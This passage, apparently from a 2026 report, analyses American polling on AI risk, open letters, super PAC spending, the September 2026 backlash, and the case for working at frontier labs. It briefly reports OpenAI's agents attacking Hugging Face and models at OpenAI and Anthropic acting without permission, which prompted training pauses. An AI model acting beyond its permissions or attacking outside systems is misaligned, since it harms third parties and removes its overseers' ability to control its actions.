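Even that quarter may not hold a considered view. In an earlier poll, YouGov asked about nine possible causes of human extinction. Seventy percent of Americans said nuclear weapons were at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, 44% said the same of AI, and 25% said the same of an alien invasion. People who answer this way are probably expressing how plausible a story sounds rather than estimating its probability. The AI figure is better evidence of how people rank dangers than of how likely they think each one is.

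### Which worries rank highest

Pollsters rarely ask about jobs, misuse, loss of control and the environment in one question, so ranking these concerns requires several polls. AP-NORC came closest when it asked how important various aims should be to the government. About eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. Ortutay and Sanders (2026) report in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that most also gave high importance to limiting environmental harm and growing the economy. About half said the same of promoting innovation, and slightly fewer of competing with China. Respondents could call every aim important, so the poll does not show whether they would put protecting workers or keeping human control first.

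Americans worry more about people misusing AI than about AI acting on its own. When Quinnipiac made respondents choose between the two, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% about autonomous AI agents. The poll came two months after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. In 2024, researchers also named malicious use and misuse more often than alignment and control.

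Many people expect AI to destroy jobs, but fewer expect to lose their own. In May 2026, CBS News (2026) polled 2,058 adults and found that 65% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs and 18% expected it to increase them. GovTech's *How many Americans are worried that AI will make their jobs obsolete?* (2026) describes a similar result from Quinnipiac's March poll, in which 70% expected fewer job opportunities but only 30% feared for their own job. Both figures had risen since April 2025, from 56% and 21%. The two expectations are compatible, since AI could eliminate one job in ten and most workers would still keep theirs.

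Results also depend on whose job the poll asks about. Saad (2026), in *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*, reports that 27% of workers worry that technology could make their own job obsolete, up seven points in a year. London Mercury's *Reuters/Ipsos poll finds growing anxiety over AI adoption* reports that in June, half of Americans feared that AI could eventually cost them or anyone in their household a job.

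Privacy and misinformation worry people at least as much as jobs do. Balara (2026), in *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks*, reports that 63% of voters thought AI hurt privacy, 56% thought it hurt job creation, and 42% thought it hurt the national economy. YouGov's March survey, *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect*, asked about technology in general rather than AI. It found that 84% were concerned about misinformation and 83% about privacy, but only 41% about a technology ending the human race.

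The public therefore probably ranks misinformation, privacy and jobs near the top of its concerns about AI, misuse above loss of control, and extinction lower down, except in polls that ask only about extinction. Environmental harm is harder to place because Democrats give it much more weight than Republicans do. This ranking matters for policy because a waiting period before a company uses its newest model in research would do little for someone who mainly objects that existing AI products collect too much data. That person may tell a pollster that AI is moving too fast without wanting any of the measures that safety advocates propose.

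### Political and national differences

Democrats now worry about AI more than Republicans do, a recent change. Pew Research Center's *Both Republicans and Democrats are more concerned than excited about AI* (2026) reports that in June 2025, 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. Republicans had been the more concerned party in earlier years. By the fall of 2026, Democrats were more concerned by 22 points on AP-NORC's question about pace. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports a similar gap in a poll from September 18 to 21, in which 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious.

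The gap seems to have opened because the left became more worried while the right's level of concern barely changed. In YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of liberals concerned that AI would end humanity rose from 42% in 2023 to 61%, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. There are two possible explanations, though the polls cannot test either. President Trump has dismissed such fears, and his opposition to a slowdown may have kept conservative concern from rising. Liberals may also have come to distrust AI companies because of their closeness to his administration.

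Supporters of both parties still lean towards caution. In Politico's poll, 58% of people who had voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 wanted a pause and 28% wanted development to continue. Trump voters were more evenly divided, with 44% wanting a pause and 40% wanting to continue. A politician who promised to speed up AI would therefore be taking a slightly less popular position even among Trump voters. But Republicans care more than Democrats about economic growth and competition with China, so accelerationists' arguments on those subjects may persuade them more easily.

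Neither party is widely trusted on AI. AP-NORC found that 23% of adults trusted the Democrats more on the issue, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither. Only 31% approved of Trump's handling of it. Party and background may also explain little of why some people worry about AI more than others. In a study of 16 worries about AI, Clearer Thinking found no significant link between politics and overall concern, and demographic characteristics accounted for only 8% of the variation between people.

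Americans under 30 were more worried about the pace of AI than those over 60 in AP-NORC's poll, contrary to the usual idea that young people welcome new technology. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports that concern among young adults continued to rise in June, along with worry about jobs. Gallup (2026) found that Americans' attitudes to AI worsened in 2026, especially among the young, after improving for two years. Young people may be more worried partly because they have more working years ahead in which AI could replace them.

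Nearly all of these polls are American, but YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* described rising concern in Britain too after the industry's warnings in September. Neither American nor British polls indicate what the public thinks in China, whose cooperation most plans for a long slowdown require.

### What changed in September 2026

In the second week of September, a researcher resigned from Anthropic over safety and Amodei called for a slower pace. Many of the polls above date from the following three weeks, but the timing alone does not show that their results were a reaction to these events.

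The Reuters/Ipsos poll provides the best before-and-after comparison because it repeats the same question. In August, 36% of Americans said AI was having a negative impact on society. Between September 17 and 20, 39% said so, the highest figure since Reuters/Ipsos first asked in March. The September poll had a three-point margin of error. If the August poll had the same margin, the margin on the change is about 4.2 points (√(3² + 3²)), so the three-point rise could easily be chance. The August figure may also include some reaction to the July attack on Hugging Face.

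Polls by Quinnipiac University (2026) suggest that most of the change came well before the resignation. The share of Americans who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026. It did not rise further over the months that included the resignation, and was 53% in September.

Comparing polls from different pollsters can support opposite conclusions. Politico's *Americans uneasy with AI, crypto even as they spend big on midterms* (2026) reported in spring that 44% thought AI was developing too quickly. Compared with that figure, AP-NORC's 64% would suggest a rise of 20 points. But TechRadar's *Most Americans think the pace of AI development is moving too fast* reported 71% from an Economist/YouGov poll that was already public by early August. Compared with that poll, AP-NORC's figure would suggest a fall of 7 points, and that the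 warnings in September had reassured people.

Even the longer trend is uncertain. *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* reports that in 2023, 49% of respondents thought AI development was too fast, 30% thought it was fine and 2.5% thought it too slow. The other 19% were unsure, whereas almost everyone in AP-NORC's poll gave an opinion. Among people with an opinion, about 60% said "too fast" in 2023 and 65% did in 2026. Much of the apparent 15-point rise may therefore have come from undecided people making up their minds or from pollsters giving them less chance to say they were unsure. Our World in Data notes that comparable long-run data on attitudes to AI are rare.

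Polls give good evidence that concern grew between early 2025 and early 2026, but only weak evidence that it jumped in September. The warnings did reach people, since 69% of respondents told Reuters/Ipsos they had followed news of AI companies calling for slower development and greater oversight. Many of them may already have been worried, and may also have discounted a warning from the industry itself. About three-quarters of Americans told Quinnipiac they had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, although about half of Politico's respondents thought AI leaders who warned of human extinction believed what they were saying.

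### How much the issue matters to voters

Far more people worry about AI than rank it among their top issues. In the survey of registered voters that Jain describes, only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. Exactly a quarter of all voters thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct but left it out of their top two. They made up more than nine in ten of those who expected extinction.

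If 27% of voters expected extinction and 25% expected it but ranked other issues higher, only about 2% both expected extinction and put AI in their top two issues. Most of the 6% who gave AI priority therefore probably had other reasons, such as jobs or data centers.

Jain's survey took place before the attack on Hugging Face and the warnings of September, so AI may have become more salient since, but it did not become one of the leading issues. YouGov's *Inflation hits a new high as Americans’ top issue* (2026) shows inflation in first place in early October, and Saad's *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (2026) lists the economy, healthcare and the war with Iran as voters' main priorities just before the November election. Both results are compatible with a rise from 6% to, say, 12%, which would be important to anyone campaigning on AI.

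Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026) reports that in Chapman University's October survey, Americans were more afraid of what AI might do to politics or the economy than of cyberterrorism, climate change or not having enough money for the future. But respondents were reacting to a list, so the ranking measures how concerned they said they were, not whether AI would come to mind unprompted.

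AI can affect how people vote even if few name it as their top issue. A truck driver who expects a self-driving truck to replace him may tell a pollster that his top issue is the economy. Still, politicians risk little by ignoring an opinion that most voters share but few act on, which helps explain why large majorities for regulation have not produced a strong federal law.

### How the public differs from researchers

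AI researchers are somewhat less likely than the public to want AI development to slow down, but much more likely to want it to speed up. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, 35% of researchers wanted AI to advance more slowly and 38% wanted it to advance faster. In the AIMS survey of the public from the same year, 49% thought development was too fast and only 2.5% thought it was too slow. The comparison is rough because the questions differed and the researchers came from many countries, but the gap of about 36 points in support for faster development is too large for those differences to explain.

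Researchers also expect more good from AI than the public does. In the University College London survey of 2024, only 9% of researchers thought its risks exceeded its benefits. In an NBC News poll of 1,000 registered voters, conducted between February 27 and March 3, 2026, 57% thought the costs outweighed the benefits and 34% thought the opposite (The Washington Times, 2026). Researchers could answer that benefits and risks were about equal, while NBC's question seems to have pushed people to choose a side, but this difference can explain only part of such a large gap. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) surveyed 1,330 adult citizens in early 2026 and found that 17% expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next decade and 42% expected a negative one.

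In two surveys, people who used AI more or said they knew more about it were more likely to be concerned that it would end humanity. In the earlier YouGov poll, 63% of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often had this concern, compared with 37% of those who never used them. MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* covers a survey from late 2024 in which 36% of all adults had it, compared with 49% of those who said they knew a great deal about AI. These results count against an argument accelerationists might make, that ordinary people fear AI because they don't understand it, at least when the fear is of extinction. People who say they know a lot about AI may not, and younger people may both use AI more and worry about it more for unrelated reasons. But if unfamiliarity caused the fear, we would expect people who used AI less or knew less about it to be more concerned.

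Interests may explain more of the gap than knowledge does. An AI researcher's skills become more valuable as the field grows, at least until AI can do the research itself. A truck driver or an illustrator has more to lose and less say in how companies use the technology. If interests do matter more, a public information campaign would do little to narrow the gap, but a policy that shared AI's gains more widely might do more.

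### Whether an argument can change people's minds

Polls show what people think after years of scattered news, but not how they would respond to a careful argument. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a test of this at Harvard on March 11, 2026. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, such as that language models may be easier to align because they learn from human writing. The audience asked questions at the end.

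About 180 people attended, and 89 of them completed matching surveys before and after. Kestin and Soares asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity if companies developed it largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from about 50% to about 70%.

The change in the median makes the event look more persuasive than it was. Respondents chose one of seven ranges, so the median can jump from one range to the next when a few people near the middle change their answers. The mean rose by only six points, from 50.5% to 56.9%. Six in ten participants gave the same answer both times, while 29 raised their estimate and six lowered it.

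People who knew little about the subject moved most.

| Prior familiarity | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert (by their own account) | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The fall among experts comes from two people, so it means almost nothing. The pattern among the others is clearer and easy to explain, since people who have already heard an argument have less reason to change their minds when they hear it again. After about an hour, confidence had also risen most among people who had known little about the subject.

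The audience was very different from the general public. They had chosen to attend an evening talk about a book with an alarming title, and 93% of them agreed beforehand that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In a 2023 poll of American voters the figure was 70%, and among Harvard undergraduates in 2024 it was about 40%. Although the survey was anonymous, some participants may also have felt they should report more worry after listening to Soares. Soares, whose persuasiveness the study measured, was also one of its two authors.

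It also lacked a comparison group and a later follow-up, so nobody can tell whether the new views lasted a week or whether an equally skilled accelerationist would have moved the same newcomers the other way. The results do suggest that people new to the subject change their views easily. Since most voters have given AI little thought, polls could shift considerably if one side argued its case better or more often than the other.

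### Whether worry changes behavior

Americans have been using AI more while growing more worried about it. Between April 2025 and March 2026, the share who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose by 11 points, while the share who had used it to research a topic rose from 37% to 51%. Over the same period, the share who had never used AI tools fell from 33% to 27% (Quinnipiac University, 2026). These national totals do not show whether the same people became more worried and used AI more. Some regular users are worried, however. Ortutay and Sanders interviewed a science teacher in Utah who regularly uses AI to prepare assignments and is deeply concerned about what it does to children.

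Differences between liberals and conservatives hint that worry might discourage regular use of AI. In March, YouGov (2026) found that very liberal Americans were more likely than very conservative ones to have tried AI (71% vs. 61%) but less likely to use it regularly (18% vs. 28%). Liberals are also more worried about AI. But they might use it less for other reasons, such as their jobs or their opinion of the companies, and in the earlier YouGov poll the most frequent users were more worried about extinction than people who never used AI.

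Evidence about wellbeing is weaker still. When YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 adult citizens in the spring how they felt about advances in AI, 54% chose "cautious", 47% "concerned" and 38% "skeptical". These answers measure stated concern, not distress. To show that anxiety about AI is harming people, researchers would have to measure sleep, mood or major decisions over time and separate the effect of AI from that of other worries, including inflation and a war. Such harm is most likely to be found in worry about work, because a worker who expects to become obsolete has a personal reason to lose sleep, retrain or put off buying a house. By Gallup's count, a little over a quarter of American workers expect to become obsolete, but the count does not show how many have done any of those things.

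## Open letters, political money and the backlash of 2026

Most AI researchers and members of the public hold mixed views about AI, but to outsiders the dispute looks like a fight between two organized sides. Open letters and political donations contribute to that impression because they express private opinions as lists of names and sums of money. In September 2026, people on each side accused the other of running a paid campaign.

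### What the letters asked for

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute organized the request for a pause, and in October 2025 it organized a statement on superintelligence. In July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, employees of frontier AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*. In November the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, released *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which is only about Anthropic.

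| Date | Request | Signers | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Train nothing stronger than GPT-4 for at least six months | Over 30,000, including Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk | No frontier AI company paused |
| October 2025 | Ban superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it can be safe and the public wants it | Over 100,000, including Bengio, Steve Bannon and Prince Harry | No American ban |
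| July 2026 | US support for international work on tools to pace AI | 1,171 company employees, including Dario Amodei | OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it; President Trump opposed a slowdown in September |
| November 2026 | Reject Anthropic's "attempt to amass power" | Over 1,000, including Nate Soares and Guillaume Verdon | Anthropic sold shares to the public the next day |

In 2023, people who mostly worked outside the frontier AI companies asked those companies to stop. In a July 2026 letter, employees of the companies asked the United States to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They asked nothing of their employers. Stan (2026) points out in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* that the letter does not call for a pause or a slowdown now.

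The July signers argue that nobody yet has the means to slow every company and country down together, which would include ways to check what rivals are training. These take time to develop, so it makes sense to start before anyone has decided to use them. Accelerationists reasonably object that a government able to slow AI development will be tempted to do so, perhaps for bad reasons.

The July letter asked for little, which made it easier for powerful people to sign. Its signers included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Company leaders also signed the Center for AI Safety's May 2023 statement on extinction, a single sentence that proposed no policy. A list of prominent signers may therefore show only that they agreed on very little.

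Signing an open letter also doesn't commit the signer to anything. Musk signed the pause letter and launched his own AI company, xAI, four months later. He may have decided he had to compete because nobody else was going to pause.

It is unclear how much any of the letters achieved. The July letter may have made it easier for company leaders to call for pacing in September, but those leaders had also seen the attack on Hugging Face and their own data on how fast AI was improving. Sam Altman was already talking about pacing on the day the letter came out. According to ABC7's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), he said on a podcast that companies might have to slow down so that society could "harden" itself against new capabilities.

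### How a letter can change what people say

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI and now chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed the July letter because it "helps establish common knowledge" that companies may need to coordinate. Something is common knowledge in a group if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone else knows it, and so on.

Suppose 60 of the 100 researchers at a company would like the option of slowing AI down. Each will say so openly only if at least 20 colleagues seem to agree, but each guesses that only ten do. So nobody speaks, which seems to confirm the guess. Then someone collects signatures in private and publishes 30 of them at once. The other 30 supporters learn that more colleagues agree with them than they thought, and now they can speak too. Support for the option suddenly seems much more common, though nobody has changed their mind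 about AI.

The same thing can happen between companies. An OpenAI researcher who would support a slowdown if Anthropic's staff did can see which of them have signed, and Anthropic's staff can see who has signed at OpenAI. This eases the distrust behind the assurance problem, but a signature doesn't let anyone check what a rival is training.

### Why the signers cannot speak for all staff

If 15,000 people (a hypothetical figure) at these companies could have signed the July letter, about 8% did. The rest would include people who disagreed with it, never saw it, wanted something stronger or dislike putting their names on public lists. Nobody can tell from the signatures how large each group is.

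Some employees may also have felt expected to sign. Anthropic endorsed the letter, and its chief executive and several co-founders signed it, so a junior researcher there took little risk by signing too. A confidential survey of all staff would be much better evidence of what employees think.

The signers had different reasons. Of the 1,171 who signed, 76 left comments. Leo Gao of OpenAI described a "deadly race" that people must slow down to survive. Edward Hughes, chief scientist of Inherent, wanted time to understand how AI changes society. Christian Ryan of Anthropic, who is not American, considered an effort backed by the United States vital to the liberties of the free world. Gao would presumably support much stronger measures than someone who signed because it seemed prudent to have a way to slow development.

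### Accelerationists and safety advocates against Anthropic

Both accelerationists and safety advocates signed the November statement, which accuses Anthropic of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it, weakening its safety pledges, and lobbying for "self-serving regulation". The signatories include e/acc founder Guillaume Verdon, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and the leaders of PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to AI development. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, says that members of this coalition "disagree on almost everything" (Constantin, 2026, *'Not a safe AI company'*).

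They could agree on the statement partly because its wording is ambiguous. Accelerationists can read "self-serving regulation" as rules too strict for Anthropic's smaller rivals, while safety advocates can read it as rules too weak to restrain Anthropic, which the Center for AI Safety accuses of lobbying to weaken safety bills. Anthropic could not satisfy all the signers, since PauseAI wants it to stop training stronger models and Verdon opposes forcing anyone to stop.

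The statement shows that distrust of Anthropic extends well beyond one camp, but it did not deter investors. *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic raised more than $81 billion the next day, in the largest initial public offering ever. However, investors had only a day to react, and the statement was also an appeal to the public and to Anthropic's staff, whose trust the company could lose more slowly.

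### Who pays for the campaigns

Two networks of political groups dominated AI-related political spending in the 2026 American elections. Both rely on super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited amounts on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. A super PAC has to name its donors, but a donor can be a nonprofit that keeps its own donors secret.

The political network Leading the Future wants a single federal law that would override stricter state rules. It started in August 2025 with plans to spend $100 million on friendly candidates of both parties (Fortune, 2025). Public First started a few months later to oppose it and supports stronger regulation. Each network has a super PAC that backs Democrats, another that backs Republicans, and a nonprofit that doesn't have to name its donors.

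The table draws on two Citation Needed trackers based on federal filings, *Leading the Future* and *Public First*. The larger figures claimed by the networks themselves come from two 2026 Axios articles, *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* and *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Total raised, by its own account | Over $140 million by April 2026 | Over $80 million by June 2026 |
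| Raised by its super PACs | $80.8 million by December | $12.9 million by October |
| Spent by its super PACs | $37.6 million by December | $23.3 million by October |
| Largest known donors | Marc Andreessen, $25 million; Ben Horowitz, $25 million; Greg and Anna Brockman, $25 million together | Anthropic, $20 million to the nonprofit; Anthropic employees, $3.2 million to the super PACs |
| Most expensive race | $8.2 million against Alex Bores | $13.2 million for Alex Bores |

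Four people gave Leading the Future's super PACs about 93% of their money. Horowitz is Andreessen's co-founder at a16z, and Greg Brockman is OpenAI's president. The network's $140 million figure may include money held by its nonprofit, or pledges that donors had not yet paid. Brockman has since told OpenAI's staff that he does not plan to give a second $25 million (Stan, 2026, *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*).

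Public First's super PACs seem to have spent more than they raised, probably because committees must report spending on election ads within a day or two but report donations less often. Their funding is harder to trace. Amodei gave $1 million under his own name, but Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, reports that Anthropic barred the nonprofit from spending the company's donation on elections. The money the nonprofit passed to the super PACs must have come from other donors. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* puts this money at $5.5 million at least, from donors who have not revealed their names.

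Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) counts more than $180 million in political donations from AI companies, their leaders and their investors before the midterms, a total that includes both OpenAI and Anthropic. The center, which wants stricter limits on election spending, worries that these few donors will drown out everyone else. However, OpenAI's president and Anthropic's chief executive were funding opposing campaigns, so the industry does not have a single political program.

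### What the money bought

Sledge calculates that the two networks spent $50.7 million on the primaries, including $21.3 million to support or oppose Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who had written an AI regulation bill and was running for Congress in New York City. Public First spent about 60% more supporting him than Leading the Future spent opposing him, but he lost in June. In Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), Bores says the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI".

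Both networks then became more cautious. By late October, only 5% of their direct spending had gone to close general-election races. Observers told Sledge that the industry had realized how unpopular AI was. The networks may also have supported likely winners to gain goodwill in Congress.

The results were bad for Leading the Future. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that most of the Republicans backed by AI super PACs lost. The network had spent $5.2 million on the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) reports that populist groups opposed to the AI industry campaigned against 11 candidates, all of whom lost, and that voters in ten states went against the industry in 40 of 41 local ballot measures on data centers.

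These results are weak evidence of how fast voters want AI to advance. Campaign groups can choose opponents who are already likely to lose, and people who vote against a data center may be thinking of noise or their electricity bills. In an NBC exit poll that Gage cites, 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote. But the pollsters raised the subject themselves and asked about the technology and the buildings as one item.

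The ads also did not always mention AI. In *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, Koltai (2026) analyzed more than 300 online video campaigns. Leading the Future's network praised a Democrat in Utah for having "fought back against MAGA", Trump's political movement, and a Republican in Texas for being a "MAGA warrior". Voters could be persuaded by either ad without endorsing any position on AI.

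The groups that want to restrain AI appear to have spent at least as much on these elections as their opponents, though estimates differ. Gage, using a tracker run by Transformer, gives $27.9 million for Leading the Future's side by November 6 and $44.4 million for safety and populist groups together. Citation Needed's total for Leading the Future is about $10 million higher. Leading the Future raised more than the groups opposing it and had $34 million left in October.

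### The backlash of September 2026

On September 8 a researcher resigned from Anthropic in a Twitter thread that soon had 173 million views. Four days later Amodei called for a slower pace. Many people on Twitter responded by attacking those who warn about AI, and Tyler Johnston, who runs The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog that criticizes AI companies over safety, tried to find out who was behind the attacks. Johnston is a participant in the dispute, but hardly an ally of Anthropic, the company accelerationists complain about most, and later signed the November statement against it.

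*Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026) used keyword searches and AI tools to collect over 10,000 tweets and identify dozens of accounts spreading the criticism. It sorted the tweets into nine lines of attack, which included calling effective altruism a "doomer cult", linking AI safety to the "woke left", criticizing METR, and arguing that existing liability law could replace new regulation. Versions of all these arguments had been around for a long time, but each became much more common immediately after the resignation.

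Many of the busiest accounts belonged to organizations with a stake in the outcome, including Leading the Future, a16z, the White House, the *All-In* podcast that David Sacks co-hosts, and Innovation Council Action, a group that campaigns against AI regulation. Johnston also found critics with no known ties to the industry, including some on the left who see fears about AI as company hype.

A later finding supports the claim that these organizations are close. Hashim (2026), in *Innovation Council’s directors include execs at David Sacks’ VC firm*, found that two of Innovation Council Action's three directors are senior executives at Craft Ventures, the investment firm that Sacks founded. Innovation Council Action's public leader is a former White House deputy chief of staff.

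### What the tweets cannot prove

The data are as consistent with many people reacting separately to the same news as with the concerted campaign Johnston describes. If critics of AI safety all read the resignation thread on the same day, their tweets would increase at the same time even if they had never spoken to each other. Industry ties give someone a motive to join in but do not show that anyone told them to. Better evidence of coordination would be private messages, payments for posts, or near-identical drafts that several accounts published in turn.

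Johnston also looked for accounts that were already promoting the criticism, so the analysis can show which of them posted most, but not what share of all skepticism about AI safety came from people with ties to the industry. Applying the same method to safety groups would be a useful check, since they surely posted more that week as well, and some of them share funders and staff.

A policy proposal also counts as an attack under the nine categories. But someone who tweets in favor of liability may still take the danger seriously. Vitalik Buterin, for example, favors liability and fears that AI could drive humans extinct.

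Johnston's analysis is good evidence that organizations with money and power helped to spread the backlash. It remains unknown whether they started or directed it.

### The case made by the backlash

Sacks speaks of a "Doomer Industrial Complex", a well-funded movement that includes former Biden administration officials. According to *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026), Sacks and his co-hosts suggested that the alarm in September was a coordinated "psyop" connected to the elections and to competition from freely available models.

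Some of this is true. Johnston acknowledges that many well-funded groups are trying to promote their message about AI risk to the public, and that any powerful interest group deserves skepticism. In July, Public First Action, the nonprofit in the Public First network, announced a $15 million campaign to win conservatives over to AI safeguards (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project*). The Center for AI Safety timed its statement to coincide with Anthropic's sale of shares. People who criticize a16z for funding political ads should be equally willing to ask who gave Public First millions in anonymous donations.

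But a funded campaign can still have a true message. Health charities pay for campaigns against smoking, and smoking does cause cancer. Many AI researchers already took the risk of extinction seriously in the 2022 survey, before either network existed. Those researchers may be wrong, but their concern did not come from a campaign in 2026.

OpenAI's president was one of the largest donors to the campaign against AI regulation, which also weakens the accusation that AI companies spread fear to get regulation that favors them. The accusation fits Anthropic better, since it has supported both the warnings and the rules, but that support does not show what its motives are.

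### The White House

President Trump joined the backlash on September 14. "I am the Hoax Buster", he wrote in a post quoted in RTL Today's *Truth Social posts* (2026), calling the idea that AI would take over and destroy the world a hoax. He compared the idea to warnings about climate change. Later that day he phoned in to a Los Angeles conference while Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was on stage, and told the audience that "the robots will not be taking over".

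He says he opposes a slowdown because it would squander America's lead over China. He also asked why chief executives would want regulations that could cripple their own companies, and wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president.

The argument about China does not depend on the danger being a hoax. Amodei takes the danger seriously and uses the same argument against a pause. Trump's two claims are also somewhat at odds, because if AI will be so powerful that the United States must not come second, it is powerful enough to need some care.

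Trump's posts don't fully reflect his administration's policy. Its restriction on foreign access to an Anthropic model in June and its agreement with China on an incident hotline suggest that officials see some danger in powerful AI. Basu calls Trump an accelerationist "from the start", which fits his wish for faster development but does not mean that he shares Verdon's hope that intelligence will one day no longer depend on biology.

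### What the labels leave out

A person can be both a "doomer" and an "accelerationist", because the first term refers to a prediction about AI and the second to a preference about its speed. Someone who thinks AI is quite likely to end in disaster might still want it soon because they are dying of a disease it could cure, or because they believe China would build it less carefully. Some people are neither, such as researchers who doubt that AI will be very dangerous and are content with its present speed.

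"Doomer" is a particularly poor description because critics use it for both Soares and Amodei, who disagree about whether anyone should be building the most capable models.

The labels are more useful for predicting political alliances. Someone who calls themselves an accelerationist probably opposes Amodei's plan and supports a federal law that overrides state laws. But even in politics there are more than two camps. Gage divides the people who influence AI policy into six factions, including right-wing populists who distrust technology companies and critics who care mainly about the ethics of present uses. She notes that sorting super PACs into "pro-innovation" and "pro-safety" hides these differences.

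Public arguments can also push people toward whichever label is closer to their views. Shultz, who distrusts both the AI companies and the vaguest predictions of doom, thinks the resignation mainly sent everyone back to their corners "with more gusto". Many of the AI scientists in the surveys saw both high risks and high benefits, and would not fit either label.

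## Whether to work at a frontier AI company

For people with the skills to build AI, the dispute over its pace is also a personal decision about whether to work at a frontier company. These companies pay extremely well, but many of their own staff think the work could end in catastrophe. Amodei joined the field in 2014 and, early in his career, came to see its risks and faced the "haunting" question of whether to work in it at all.

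Whether to work at a frontier AI company depends on the job as well as the company. A researcher who makes models more capable may have the opposite effect on risk from one who tests them for dangerous behavior, even at the same company.

### The case for joining

One reason to join is that the work will go ahead anyway. A company that recruits thousands of people will not stop because one person turns down a job. This shows only that refusing does little good, so people usually add that careful staff make the work safer. If Amodei is right that the risk depends on developers' choices, careful employees matter a great deal, because employees make most of those choices.

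Mrinank Sharma, for example, worked at Anthropic for two years. In a resignation letter quoted in NE Herald's *Mrinank Sharma*, he lists his work on why models flatter their users, defenses against AI-assisted bioterrorism, and one of the first AI safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use). An academic could have studied flattery with a publicly available model, but Sharma also helped put the bioterrorism defenses into Anthropic's products, which nobody outside the company could have done.

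Safety research also needs access to the best models, and employees often see a new model months before the public does. Even METR could investigate the Hugging Face attack only because OpenAI let its staff in. This reason to join a company will matter less if outside evaluators get the employee-like access that Amodei wants for them.

### The case against joining

A skilled recruit may speed up the race. Several of Anthropic's founders worried about safety while they were at OpenAI, where they helped scale up GPT-2 and GPT-3, the language models that preceded ChatGPT. Anthropic now competes in the race those models helped start. Perhaps other researchers would have scaled up language models soon afterwards, but the example shows that people who worry about safety can still do a great deal to bring the danger closer.

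Pay can also distort a person's judgment. Companies usually grant shares that vest on a set date, and employees who leave before then lose them. Suppose an employee begins to have doubts two months before shares worth $300,000 vest. Putting off the decision is then worth about $5,000 a day, and after those two months there will be another batch to wait for. Loyalty also pushes the employee toward staying, since most of their friends may by then be colleagues who have decided to stay.

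Some evidence suggests that money does not simply make people less worried. Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, wrote in September that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns*). Senior staff tend to own the most shares, so they would be the least worried if wealth reduced concern. But this is only Marks's impression of his colleagues, and money could still keep worried people from acting on their worries.

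The third objection is that safety work can make a company look more responsible than it is. Marks writes that researchers have no reliable way to align AI systems, only methods that "nudge" them towards better behavior. If customers and politicians take a safety team as proof that the problem is solved, the team may do harm even if its research is good. A recruit can check for this by asking whether the safety team has ever delayed anything. The record in 2026 is mixed. Nolan reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both took steps to pause training while they investigated incidents in which their models acted without permission, but that OpenAI began training a significantly more powerful model on August 28.

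### Whether someone else would do the job

Joining a company changes only what would not have happened otherwise. A recruit's effect is therefore the difference between that person's work and the work of whoever would have taken the job instead, plus the effect of any increase in the total number of researchers:

effect of joining = (y − r) + h × r

Here y is the effect of the recruit's work, r is the effect of the replacement's work, and h is the chance that the job would stay empty if the recruit refused it.

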